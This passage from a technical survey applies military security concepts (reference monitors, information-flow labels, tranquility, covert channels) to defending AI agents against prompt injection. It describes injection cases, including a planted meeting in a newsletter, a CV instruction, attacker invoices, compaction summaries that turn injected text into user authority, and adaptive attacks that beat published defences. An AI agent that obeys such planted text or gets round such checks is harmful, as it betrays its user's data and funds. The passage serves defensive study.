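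The researchers used two kinds of training example. In the first, the lower-ranked instructions were compatible with the higher-ranked ones. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" across different ranks and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as a conflict. Applied strictly, that rule would stop the office assistant from acting on the colleague's request for a meeting.

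The trained model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, did better on all the main tests of robustness. The largest improvement, 63%, was in resisting attempts to extract the system message. The model also resisted some attacks that the training had not covered, although it sometimes refused harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still succeed. The model learned to follow the ranking in training, and it may fail to do so when it processes an unfamiliar sentence.

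*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The defences worked by training the model, changing its prompt or filtering its input, and the original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and people competing for prizes. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the human attackers beat all of them. The original tests had mostly used attacks written before the attacker knew about the defence. Anderson's panel had made the same complaint about systems that survived a single team of attackers.

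### Repeated attempts and low stakes

A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025 that has since been replaced, reports a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt on a test of prompt injection. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, evidently because the model resisted some attacks much more consistently than others.

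For some tasks, a low rate of successful attacks is good enough. Suppose one hostile page in a thousand succeeds. If success costs the user $3, the price of Zscaler's fake licence key, the average loss is less than a cent per hostile page. If the agent controls a wallet holding $150,000, roughly what Bankrbot lost, the average loss is $150 per hostile page. A person who wants a summary of public news may reasonably rely on the model's training, provided the agent has no private data and cannot send anything. These averages hold only if the rate stays the same, and an attacker who finds wording that works can use it on everyone who runs the same model.

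There is a good case for using both outside checks and training. An outside check limits what a subverted model can do, while training makes subversion less likely. Training also covers harms that labels cannot describe, such as a misleading summary. Outside checks are often looser than their designers would like, because strict ones like SPA's block many ordinary tasks. A company might well relax the checks for some arguments, which would leave the model's own resistance as the only protection for them.

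### Where an outside check sits

The natural place to check a tool call is after the model proposes it and before it runs. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, allows this through function middleware, which receives the tool's name and arguments. The middleware can let the call continue, change it, or return a refusal without running the tool. In the office example, it could look up the labels, find that the newsletter has made the context untrusted, and refuse to forward the merger email whatever reason the model gave.

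Middleware of this kind can meet Anderson's requirements, but the framework does not guarantee that it will:

- **Tampering.** The model cannot change the middleware just by producing text. A coding agent that can edit files on the same machine might be able to, unless the operating system prevents it.
- **Complete checking.** The middleware sees only the calls that pass through it. If a model provider runs a web search on its own servers, middleware on the developer's machine cannot stop that search.
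- **Size.** A comparison of labels takes a few lines of code, but the developer also has to trust the framework that calls it.

Two research designs from 2026 specify more of the policy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* presents SEAgent, which applies mandatory access control, the military approach in which users and their programs cannot waive the rules. SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved between agents and tools, assigns attributes to each of them, and checks their interactions against policies based on those attributes. The graph is particularly useful when several agents work together, because an agent with few permissions may get a more powerful one to act for it. In the Grok incident, a check of Bankrbot's call alone would have found an ordinary transfer, but a record of the information flow would have shown that the command came from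 a stranger's post.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* proposes the Trinity architecture, which combines three mechanisms. The agent can take only actions from a fixed set, and a reference monitor must approve each one. Labels stop data from leaking between areas that should be separate. One component reads outside material and another acts, as in CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. The paper argues that training can reduce the rate of successful attacks but cannot rule out unauthorised actions. That is right about authorisation, but a monitor can still approve a harmful action if the policy permits it.

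The enforcing program should also check each call against the labels in force when the model proposes it. Checking every access in full was slow on early computers, so some kernels checked a program's first request for a file and then gave the program a token for later use. Schaefer describes how this made it difficult for an owner to withdraw permission immediately. Some systems applied the change only to new requests. An agent would have the same problem if it received permission to send email at the start of a task and then read the newsletter. Checking every call adds little delay, since comparing a few labels is much quicker than running a large model.

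### What everyone still has to trust

Military kernels grew over time. MITRE's demonstration kernel had about 1,000 instructions. SCOMP's kernel had roughly 10,000 lines of code, and another 10,000 lines of trusted software ran outside it. Digital Equipment Corporation's later kernel for its VAX computers had almost 50,000 executable statements.

Part of the growth came from ordinary services that could not work under the rules. A print spooler, for example, has to run at Top Secret to read Top Secret files. The ban on writing down then stops it from putting an unclassified document in the queue for an unclassified printer. Designers exempted the spooler from the ban and trusted it not to mix the levels. Backup programs and network connections needed similar exemptions, and each exempt program also had to be verified. *Trusted software verification*, a case study of SCOMP, points out that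 researchers knew much less about verifying such programs than about verifying kernels.

The terminology also changed. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, included these trusted services in the trusted computing base, along with the basic protection that a kernel provides. The Orange Book's definition was broad enough to cover an entire computer system, though the Department of Defense warned that confidence falls as the amount of trusted code grows. The Orange Book also required the monitor to be sufficiently simple, where Anderson had required it to be small. Schaefer defends that change because a short program can still be hard to understand, but he thinks the vaguer term "trusted computing base" led people to abandon the demand for simplicity.

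An agent with an outside check no longer has to trust the model to obey the policy, but it still depends on several other things:

- **Labels.** If a tool marks a stranger's email as trusted, the check will treat it as trusted.
- **Policies.** Someone has to decide which calls are consequential and who may receive what. A policy that allows payments to any account will allow a payment to a thief.
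- **The user's request.** A worker who pastes a paragraph from a web page into the request gives it the worker's own authority. The same is true of anyone who takes over the worker's account. Anderson's design likewise assumed that the computer had correctly identified its users.
- **Other software.** The tools must do what their descriptions say, and the agent's program, the operating system and the hardware must all work.

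Even a small, well-built monitor can fail because of something beneath it. In the early 1970s, Schaefer's company and IBM tested VM/370, which let each user run a separate operating system on what appeared to be a private machine. The program that kept these machines apart was small and well structured, but the team still took control of it. In many cases the program had faithfully reproduced security flaws in the design of IBM's hardware, with no coding error of its own. A monitor for agents that faithfully applies a wrong label would fail in much the same way.

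An agent's trusted base is likely to grow as it gains tools. The code that compares labels stays the same, but each new tool needs code to label its results and a policy for its use. Some developers may be tempted to have a language model do this work, by deciding which emails are trustworthy or writing a policy for each request. A model that labels emails has to read them, so an attacker could write a hostile email that causes the model to mark it as trusted. A model that writes the policy from the user's request alone is safer because it can finish before any email arrives, but the monitor will still enforce any mistakes in that policy.

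## Labels that only become more restrictive

A monitor that compares labels needs a label for the program making a request as well as for the data. The simplest choice is to fix the program's label when it starts. People who log in at Secret then work at Secret all day, and everything they write is labeled Secret, even a shopping list. Under the more convenient high-water mark rule, a program starts out unclassified and takes on the most restrictive confidentiality label of anything it has read. When someone with a Top Secret clearance opens a Confidential email, the session moves up to Confidential and does not move back down.

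A program with label L that reads a file with label F then has the label L ⊔ F, where ⊔ is the join, and anything it writes afterwards gets that label. The low-water mark applies the same rule to integrity, so a program counts as trusted only as long as everything it has read is trusted.

The high-water mark is older than the Bell-LaPadula model. ADEPT-50, a system for IBM's System/360 mainframes, used a version of it in 1967–68, with levels and compartments for users, terminals, jobs and files. ADEPT-50 applied the high-water mark to programs rather than to each running copy of a program, which left the system open to Trojan horses.

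### Secret Crypto, then Secret Nuclear

Suppose a program works with files from two compartments, Crypto and Nuclear.

1. It reads a file marked Secret Crypto. Its own label becomes Secret Crypto, and it creates a temporary file with the same label.
2. It reads a file marked Secret Nuclear. Its label becomes Secret Crypto Nuclear.
3. It tries to save its work in the temporary file. The ban on writing down blocks this, because the temporary file lacks the Nuclear codeword.
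4. It creates a new file, which gets the label Secret Crypto Nuclear whatever it contains.

The failure at step 3 causes problems for ordinary software because programmers assume that a program can keep writing to a file it has just created. Here, the program loses that permission partway through the job. Most applications needed changes before they could run on a multilevel system.

Step 4 produces overclassification. The new file might hold telephone numbers unrelated to either project, but only people with both codewords may open it. If a later program reads that file along with one from a third compartment, its output will need three codewords. Eventually, nobody may hold all the codewords a file needs. The same happens with lists of permitted readers. If Ann and Bob may read one document, Bob and Cara a second, and Ann and Cara a third, then any two of the documents have a reader in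 common, but nobody is allowed to read a report that draws on all three.

Labels reach this point quickly. In the military lattice that Sandhu cites, with four levels and eight categories, a program's label can change at most 11 times, through three increases in level and eight added categories. It is then at the top, and the rule provides no way to lower it. In practice, systems tended either to end up with everything in the highest compartment or to split into thousands of small compartments that could not exchange data. Operators now generally handle codewords with ordinary file permissions, outside the multilevel security mechanisms.

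### LOMAC and self-revocation

LOMAC, which Timothy Fraser described in 2000, brought the low-water mark to Linux. It had two integrity levels, with system files trusted and the network untrusted. LOMAC demoted a server program to untrusted as soon as the program received network traffic. An attacker who then took over the program and got an administrator's command line still could not change the password file.

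This protection required no changes to most programs, but it caused self-revocation, the integrity version of step 3. A program that creates a trusted file and then reads something untrusted can no longer write to its own file. The protection also interfered with routine services. A logging program, for example, has to accept messages from untrusted programs and still write to protected logs, so it had to be trusted with an exemption.

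Since Vista, Windows has avoided self-revocation by not lowering a program's label when it reads less trusted data. Its default rule stops less trusted programs, such as the browser, from writing to more trusted files, but does not restrict reading. A trusted program that opens a malicious download therefore keeps its label and its access.

### Tranquility

The Bell-LaPadula rules did not settle whether labels may change while the system runs. John McLean exposed the gap with an imaginary design called System Z, which lets users ask the administrator to declassify any file temporarily. Anyone can then read any secret without breaking either rule. David Bell objected that his model did not allow label changes, but McLean replied that nothing in the model ruled them out.

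The fix was to add a tranquility property. Under strong tranquility, labels never change while the system is running. Weak tranquility allows label changes that don't violate the security policy.

A high-water mark needs weak tranquility because the program's label has to change. Weak tranquility also makes self-revocation hard to avoid. Suppose a program opens an unclassified file for writing and then reads a secret. If it kept access to the file, it could write the secret there, so the system has to withdraw that access. Strong tranquility removes this problem, but the program must start with the most restrictive label it might need, so it overclassifies its work from the beginning.

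### One newsletter and every later call

An agent whose software labels each answer with the join of the labels of everything in the context follows both the high-water mark and the low-water mark. With only two integrity values, the integrity label can change just once, so after reading the newsletter, the office assistant can't make any consequential calls for the rest of the session.

The order of events matters, as it did for LOMAC. If the assistant had read the colleague's email, added the meeting to the calendar and only then opened the newsletter, the check would have allowed the calendar entry. An agent can therefore lose its permissions by reading something it did not need. Costa and colleagues saw this in a Slack task where the user had already named the channel. The model listed all the channels anyway, and because channel names were untrusted, the context became untrusted too.

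They measured the overall effect of the label checks on task completion, using AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no attacks. Each result is an average of five runs. Their basic planner puts every tool result straight into the context. Without the checks, it completed 75.0% of the workspace tasks, 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks. With the checks, those figures fell to 37.0%, 37.5% and 20.0%.

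The travel tasks showed no such drop. The agent completed 70.0% of them without the checks and 73.0% with them, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Many of these tasks use tools that the policy permits in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks, and nothing did. How much the checks reduce task completion therefore depends on what the agent has to do after reading untrusted text, since it can still look up hotels but can no longer pay a bill.

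The labels were also stricter than an office might choose. If any AgentDojo attack used a field, such as the body of an email, Costa and colleagues labelled that field untrusted everywhere, even in messages from coworkers.

### Hiding text the planner does not need

FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, tries to keep the context's label from changing in the first place. It relies on the fact that an agent often has to move text without reading it. In the office example, it works as follows:

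1. The email tool returns three messages with a label on each field.
2. The program compares each label with the label of the context. It adds a field to the context if that would not make the context's label more restrictive. Otherwise it stores the text in memory and puts a variable name in its place.
3. The planner, which is the model that chooses tool calls, sees the name and can use it as an argument, for example in a call that forwards the stored text to someone.
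4. Just before the call runs, the program replaces the name with the stored text. The checks use the label of that text for the argument and the label of the context for the decision to make the call.

If the task requires a summary, the planner can use a quarantined model, which has no tools, to write one from the stored text. The summary goes into another variable, whose label is the join of the labels of the summary's inputs. The planner can also read a variable directly, but then the context takes on that variable's label.

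If the senders' addresses are trusted and public, the planner sees three addresses and three variable names, and it opens only the colleague's email. The calendar entry and the message to the manager then pass the checks. The merger email and the newsletter stay in memory. The planner would miss a genuine meeting request in the newsletter unless the policy let it act on a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model.

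The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without attacks. The o1 model, also from OpenAI, reasons at length before answering.

| Setting | GPT-4o, basic, no checks | GPT-4o, basic, checks | GPT-4o, FIDES, checks | o1, basic, no checks | o1, basic, checks | o1, FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
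| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

With the checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o, averaged over the four settings, and about 16 points higher with o1. It did worse on travel, where the checks could lower the basic planner's completion rate only slightly and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, a mistake o1 made less often.

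Both models are old now, and a current one would probably handle variables even better, which would help more in some settings than in others. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether the agent has to see tool results before it can choose its next step. Only 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks require this, so there is plenty of room for improvement in those settings. The shares are 43.8% in banking and 42.9% in Slack. If FIDES completed every other task and none of these, it would score about 56% in banking and 57% in Slack, and o1 was already close to both figures. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity check is meant to prevent.

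A simpler version of the design hides untrusted results from the planner and gives it no way to inspect them. With the checks on, GPT-4o still completed 44% of travel tasks, while o1 completed 4%. GPT-4o succeeded partly by guessing, in some cases recommending the right hotel without having seen any ratings.

Without checks, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, they counted none against either. They did not count attacks that did something the policy allowed, such as adding a calendar event with no other participants, so the newsletter's false meeting could have gone through.

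The policies in these tests were also looser than the integrity check as first defined. For a payment, the program checked whether the decision to pay was trusted but ignored the labels of the arguments, so a hidden account number from an attacker's invoice would have passed. SPA checks every argument, which helps explain why it completes so few tasks.

Hidden text in an email might also tell the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, which the planner would then send without reading. For confidentiality, FIDES guarantees only what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which requires any given sequence of tool calls to have the same public effects on two mailboxes that differ only in their confidential emails. An observer could still learn confidential information from which sequence the agent chooses. To prevent that, the program would have to block almost every public action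 after the agent had used a tool that might read confidential data.

### Labelling only what influenced the answer

Another remedy lets the model read everything and then asks which parts it needed. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use the established term "label creep" for the build-up of restrictions. Their method has four steps, given here for a context with trusted and untrusted documents:

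1. Run the model on the whole context and keep its answer.
2. Remove the untrusted documents and calculate how likely the model would be to give the same answer without them.
3. If the answer is almost as likely as before, run the model again on the trusted documents alone.
4. Return the new answer, labelled as trusted. If the answer in step 2 became much less likely, return the original one, labelled as untrusted.

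Step 2 uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. If the model gives the n tokens of an answer the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). The answer passes if removing the documents raises its perplexity by no more than a chosen tolerance, λ.

This method could separate the real meeting from the planted one if it were applied to tool calls. The colleague's email is enough to produce the call for Thursday at ten, so the program could regenerate that call without the newsletter and label it trusted. The call for the planted meeting would be very unlikely without the newsletter, so it would stay untrusted and the check would block it.

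The method is safe even when step 2 goes wrong, because the second run excludes the untrusted documents. An attacker who makes the test give the wrong result can make the answer worse but cannot insert text into it. The method does not keep the choice between the two answers secret. That choice depends on the whole context, so someone who sees a "public" label on an answer learns that the confidential documents made little difference to it.

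Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2, an early family of open models. In one test, each question came with 14 documents that all had different labels, giving 16,384 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right combinations for 86% of the questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for only 2% with the smaller version of Llama-2 and 13% with the larger. The method did less well on real prose. On pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, it improved the label in 57% of the cases where that was possible with the smaller model, and 39% with the larger. On a small set of 40 agent conversations written by hand, it gave a less restrictive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases.

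With two labels, the method requires one extra scoring run and one extra answer. With many labels that are not comparable, the number of combinations to test can grow exponentially. The method cannot help when the agent needs the untrusted document, such as an invoice it has to pay.

### Measuring influence in bits

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly each part of the context influenced the output. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF calculates how much small random changes to a passage's embeddings would shift the model's next-token probabilities. It expresses the result in bits, as the amount of information the output carries about those changes.

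In one example, a company's agent screens job applicants under a rule that requires five years of experience. One CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the CV's instruction, 27 to the company's rule and 16 to the rest of the context. A program could treat that pattern as a sign that untrusted text had controlled the decision.

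The score is ½ log det(I + τM), where τ is the size of the random changes and I is the identity matrix. The matrix M describes how sensitive the output is to a change in each direction. Štorek and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that the true flow of information is at most this score plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero.

That guarantee covers only tiny changes to a passage, whereas an attacker replaces the whole passage. The score can also miss a planted instruction, because M depends on the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p lists the probabilities of the possible next tokens. If one token has probability 1, this matrix and the score are both zero, even if the planted instruction caused that probability. Ranking passages by score, as the tests did, can still pick out the most influential one when all the scores are small.

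Calculating M in full is too slow for large models, so the program estimates a simpler quantity from random samples. Its bound then holds only with a chosen probability. By the paper's formula, keeping the error within 10% with 99% confidence would take about 400 samples.

The system also needs a way to decide how much influence is too much. Štorek and colleagues can have a language model judge this by examining the passages that GIF singles out. With a small model, Qwen 3 8B, as the judge, the combination was at least as accurate as GPT-5.5 alone and cost up to 81 times less. GIF found nearly all the relevant flows in their tests, but an attacker's text can also mislead the judge.

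### Labels on stored results

Starting a new session clears the context and its label. If the agent keeps anything from the old session, it must keep the labels too. Girrens and Wang designed SPA for this case. It stores each result separately with its label and a description that the planner wrote before the tool ran. When the user asks on Tuesday to pay Monday's invoice, the planner receives the description but not the invoice. The stored account number still has its untrusted label, so the check blocks the payment. A summary gets the labels of the text it came from, so an attacker can't remove the untrusted label by having the agent rewrite the invoice.

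Labelling each stored item separately also limits how far a restriction spreads. An agent with one long context would still be untrusted on Tuesday because of a web page it read on Monday. In SPA, Tuesday's request starts unrestricted and becomes restricted only if its plan retrieves a restricted item.

To test this, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests and ran them with gpt-5.4-nano. With the checks on, when an earlier request had stored what a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 90% of the time, so descriptions are usually enough for planning. The checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, much as they did for single requests.

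The security results provide little evidence about memory. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time without the checks and 0.2% with them, and only 0.6% of the time even when the planner could read the stored text directly. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the standard attack hardly tests for instructions that lie dormant until a later request.

### When a summary counts as the user's words

Long sessions create a similar problem even without stored files. When the context approaches the model's size limit, many agents compact it by having a model summarise the earlier messages, then continue from the summary. By the join rule, a summary of a session that included the newsletter is untrusted. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the agent's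 software inserted the summary as a message from the user.

This breaks weak tranquility, since text from a stranger acquires the user's authority without anyone deciding that it should. It matters most for defences that work out an agent's permissions from the user's request, such as Progent. In Progent, a model reads the request and lists the permitted tools and arguments, and ordinary code enforces the list. The model normally writes this list once per session. Fei and colleagues had it write a new list for each request, because the agent completed 41 of 60 second tasks that way and only 7 with a fixed list.

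In one of their examples, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user asked only for information. The session is then compacted, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as a request and permits a transfer to the attacker's account. In 30 runs of such banking tasks, the new permissions named the attacker's account 16 times. When the same kind of summary appeared as a tool result, the new permissions named that account in none of 28 runs.

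Newer models write safer summaries but still miss some threats. Two recent OpenAI models flagged the planted instruction as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that mentioned the attacker's account, but they rarely flagged an account number that appeared as plain data. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number, and the agent then read a notice with a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The permissions allowed payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when another did. When the same models worked from the user's own messages, they never allowed payment to that account.

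Better summaries cannot solve this completely. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees only text, with no record of who wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the probabilities that the system accepts an account number from a genuine notice and from a forgery, and let P_L and P_A be the distributions of the two kinds of text. Then p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A), where TV is the total variation distance, which measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. If forgeries look exactly like genuine notices, the distance is zero, and the system must accept account numbers from forgeries at least as often as from genuine notices.

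The solution is to keep the user's messages separate from the summary. The agent still reads the summary, but the model that writes the permissions receives only what the user typed, word for word and in order. In 40 sessions with attacks, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent was reading the summary, compared with seven without this protection. Summarising itself reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, from 27 of 40 without a summary to 19 when the summary appeared as a tool result. The protection also does not help when the user tells the agent to pay whatever account a notice gives.

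OpenAI made a related change in October 2026, when the component of Codex that reviews risky actions began treating summaries as the assistant's words. That may be enough while the history stays inside one program. But some agents save their history or standing instructions in files they can edit, and an agent compromised by prompt injection could add a fake user message. Fei and colleagues therefore attach a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets no permissions.

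## Covert channels

Even if every label is correct, a program can reveal confidential information without putting it in anything labeled. An agent that never sends a confidential merger email to an outsider might still reveal something about it if the email's contents affect which website the agent visits. Military designers called such routes covert channels and spent two decades finding them, measuring them, and trying to limit how fast they leaked information.

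### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The customer needs the program's answer but doesn't want the data to reach the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such a leak the confinement problem. He noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves no evidence.

Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious. The program could save the data in a file its owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could also hide information in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. In the last leak on the list, the program varies how much it calculates and how often it uses the disk, and another program run by the owner detects the resulting changes in the machine's speed. He pointed out that a suitable code would get the message through reliably however small the effect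 was, though perhaps very slowly.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would be impractical, because it could not even use the operating system. Lampson proposed letting the customer dictate everything the program could vary, including the bill and the load on the machine. The operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. He expected this to be inefficient, and suggested that customers who could accept some leakage might just limit its rate. Most of the military work did the latter.

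### Storage channels and timing channels

Lampson used "covert" only for channels like the load on the machine. The Orange Book, the Pentagon's standard for secure computers, used the term more broadly and distinguished two types.

In a storage channel, one program changes something stored on the machine and another program detects the change. In an example from *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a program working with secrets fills a table that the whole system shares, and a program at a lower level finds that the table is full. In a timing channel, one program changes how long something takes for another, as when two programs share a processor and one makes the other wait. The bill is a permitted flow rather than a storage or timing channel, because the owner is supposed to receive it. This is true even if the program hides data in the amount.

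*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explains that storage and timing channels are not fundamentally different in theory. In practice, designers can often remove a storage channel by changing the operating system. Giving each level its own table would close the channel in the Multics example, but it would waste space when one level needs more room and another needs less. Timing channels that come from shared processors and memory remain as long as programs at different levels use that hardware at the same time.

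Gligor also points out that covert channels matter only where compulsory rules have blocked the open routes. Under ordinary file permissions, a Trojan horse can copy a secret into a file the spy can read. Likewise, an agent whose outgoing messages nobody checks can put the merger email in a message.

Attackers can use covert channels to sabotage a system as well as to leak secrets. In one of Gligor's examples, a trusted user runs a cheque-printing program that contains a Trojan horse. The integrity rules stop the program from reading input from less trusted users, but one of those users can signal to the Trojan horse through a covert channel and have it print cheques that nobody should receive.

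### Noninterference

The Bell-LaPadula rules cover only reading and writing, so a system can obey them and still leak information through the load on the machine. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a stricter requirement, noninterference, under which what public users observe must not depend on what confidential users do.

Let p be the public inputs to a system, let c and c′ be any two sets of confidential inputs, and let out(p, c) be everything that public users can observe. Noninterference requires

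out(p, c) = out(p, c′) for every p, c and c′.

The strength of the requirement depends on how "observe" is defined. Suppose an unclassified command gives the same answer whatever the Secret users are doing, but takes longer when they are busy. The system meets the requirement if out covers only the text of the answer, but violates it if out also includes the response time.

Useful systems often have to break the rule. A login screen must tell visitors whether they typed the right password, and its answer depends on the confidential password. A statistics office that publishes average pay reveals something about individual salaries. Very few products have met the requirement, and those were about as simple as switches and one-way filters.

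### The Orange Book's speed limits

Designers could not remove every covert channel, so the Department of Defense set limits on how fast a channel could leak data. The Orange Book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three thresholds.

| Speed of the channel | Guidance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too fast for a system that claims to be secure | Many computer terminals of the time ran at about this speed |
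| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Such channels are built deep into the design and may be very expensive to slow down |
| Over 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to record their use where possible | Recording need not slow the system, and helps administrators catch serious leaks |

Manufacturers had to search for storage channels from class B2 upwards, and for timing channels as well from B3. The bandwidth limits were compromises between security and performance. In the guide that the government published to help manufacturers meet the standard, Gligor concedes that no specific policy justifies the figures of 1 and 0.1 bits per second.

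Some channels were easy to slow down. Many operating systems numbered new processes consecutively, so a program that started two processes could tell from their numbers whether another program had started one in between. Gligor puts the speed of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second, and says that random numbering could make it negligible with almost no downside. Running decoy programs to create noise reduced the speed of typical channels by up to about 75%, but also slowed the machine.

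Recording the use of covert channels had limited value. A log can show that someone used a channel but not what they sent, because the sender can encrypt it first. For some timing channels, recording anything is impractical.

### Photographs and encryption keys

A covert channel that carries one bit per second is very slow for leaking a photograph but fast for leaking an encryption key. Gligor compares satellite images of 512 by 512 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, to 64-bit keys that each last for an eight-hour session. An image has about 2.1 million bits, so it would take 24 days to leak at that rate. A key would take 64 seconds, and a spy could use it for the rest of the session.

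Gligor sets very different limits for the two cases. For a system that holds 10,000 images, he would accept a channel of 10,000 bits per second, since a spy would need more than an hour to get even 0.2% of them and the auditors would probably notice. For the keys, 0.1 bits per second is too fast, because a key would leak in under 11 minutes. He suggests 0.002 bits per second, so that a key would expire before the spy had all of it. The limit for images assumes that the spy wants a large share of the collection, since a single image would leak in three and a half minutes.

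Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, rejected limiting the speed of covert channels as a solution for most systems. Sometimes the secret is the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and a slow channel only delays the leak. Even a channel so noisy that it carries a millionth of a bit per second would deliver the answer in less than twelve days. They allowed some exceptions, such as tactical information that stops being secret before it can leak, and installations where everyone is cleared for everything. Otherwise, they wanted designers to eliminate the channels by no longer running different security levels on the same processor.

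### Fuzzy time

A program needs a clock to receive a message through a timing channel. Hu, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, used this fact to protect the company's security kernel for VAX computers. The worst channel, which could carry more than 1,000 bits per second, came from processors that shared a connection to memory. A Secret program could flood the connection with requests or leave it idle, and an unclassified program on another processor could detect the difference by timing its own requests.

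Hu's technique, called fuzzy time, made all the clocks available to a program inaccurate. The kernel held back timer signals, notices of completed disk operations and anything else that could serve as a clock, and released them at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The receiving program got about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000, and the sending program could not tell when those readings happened.

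Digital's engineers wrote a program to exploit the channel and found that it now carried less than 10 bits per second. Fuzzy time used only 5–6% of the processor's capacity. Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, objected that the test measured only that attack's speed and that a cleverer attack might be faster. Neither Hu nor Gray could calculate the channel's maximum rate. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of a system with fuzzy time and predicted that the channel would carry roughly 50 bits per second. Both figures are well above the Orange Book's limit of one bit per second.

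The technique also kept programs that need accurate time from running properly, and nobody had measured how much the delays slowed responses to users. Gray proposed an alternative in which the connection to memory switches at random between a secure mode and an ordinary one. Designers could then calculate exactly how much security they gained for a given loss of speed, and could close the channel completely by keeping the connection in secure mode. Digital had cancelled its kernel before Gray's paper appeared.

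### The Pump

The Bell-LaPadula rules let an unclassified system send messages to a Secret one, but the sender needs acknowledgements to know whether a message arrived or must be sent again. A Trojan horse on the Secret side can leak information to the unclassified system by varying how long it takes to acknowledge each message.

Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, calculated how fast that would be. Suppose the Trojan horse can reply after a time θ to signal 0, or after 2θ to signal 1. A sequence of replies lasting a total time k must start with one of these, so the number of possible sequences is

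N(k) = N(k − θ) + N(k − 2θ).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor approaching (1 + √5)/2 at each step. The channel therefore carries log₂((1 + √5)/2)/θ, or about 0.69/θ, bits per unit of time. If θ is 10 milliseconds, that is about 69 bits per second. Using more than two delays can raise the rate to at most 1/θ, or 100 bits per second for the same θ.

The Naval Research Laboratory's solution was a trusted device called the Pump, which sits between the two systems. It stores each incoming message in a buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself, so the acknowledgement's timing normally reveals nothing to the unclassified system about when the Secret system replied. When the buffer is full, however, the Pump must wait until the Secret system accepts a message, and a Trojan horse could keep the buffer full to exploit this. The Pump therefore adds random delays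 to its acknowledgements. These limit the speed of the channel without closing it, and they don't increase the average wait when there is no Trojan horse.

### When a refusal reveals the secret

An access check can leak information even when it works correctly. Suppose a clerk with no clearance tries to create a file called "agents", and a Secret file with that name already exists. If the system blocks the request, the clerk learns that the Secret file exists. If the system allows it, there are two files with the same name. This is an example of polyinstantiation, which means keeping different versions of an item for different security levels.

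Separate directories usually solve the problem for files, but databases are harder. Suppose a Secret user loads a ship with missiles for Iran. A clerk who sees no cargo in the database may think the ship is empty and assign it another load. The American solution is a cover story, so the clerk's version might list engine spares for Cyprus. The British system replies "classified". A cover story can mislead people into acting on it, for instance by adding a container of ammunition for Cyprus. The British reply is simpler to engineer but reveals that something is being hidden, and in practice staff tend to need higher clearances to do their work.

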